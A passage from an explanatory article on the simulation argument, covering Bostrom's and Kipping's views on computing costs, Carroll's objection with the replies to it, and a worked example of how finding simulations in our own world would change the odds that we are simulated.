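Bostrom expects simulators to control this expense by keeping simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, or by ending a civilization's simulation soon after it starts using too much. Most civilizations would then be simulated and never run simulations themselves. Kipping's model gives a similar result. Each world that runs simulations runs λ of them, a fraction p of those run their own, and the process stops when the next level would have too little computing power to simulate conscious beings. Almost all worlds are then at the bottom level. Their share is about 1 − 1/(pλ), or 99 percent if every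 world above the bottom runs a hundred simulations.

The physicist Sean Carroll sees a contradiction in the argument. If it works, we should expect to live in one of the many worlds with too few resources to simulate anyone, but it starts from the premise that worlds like ours can simulate people. Chalmers answers that we should compare ourselves only with people who have experiences like ours, and that those experiences already indicate a world with ample resources. Kipping suggests that people in the worlds that can't simulate anyone could still build impressive simulations that fall just short of consciousness, and so might believe that simulating conscious people was possible. If so, they could also discover that simulating a conscious person takes more resources than they could ever have, and they would be wrong to conclude from this that nobody was simulating them.

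Running a conscious simulation on one of our own computers would refute the strongest form of the cost objection, but Kipping and Thomas disagree about how it would affect the probability that we are simulated. Kipping thinks we would then almost certainly be simulated. Thomas says the probability need not even rise, because most simulated worlds contain no simulations, so finding some in ours would suggest that we are near the top of the hierarchy of simulations.

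A small example shows that both can be right. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody ever simulates people. Otherwise, the base-level world runs a hundred simulations, and each of those runs a hundred more, which run none. If we find that our world runs simulations, we can rule out the first possibility and the innermost simulations. That leaves 101 worlds we might be in, a hundred of them simulated, so the odds that we are simulated are 100 to 1. Under averaging, the odds were about even before the discovery, so the discovery raises them about a hundredfold. If we instead count people, and every world has the same population, the odds were about 5,000 to 1, so the discovery cuts them to about a fiftieth.
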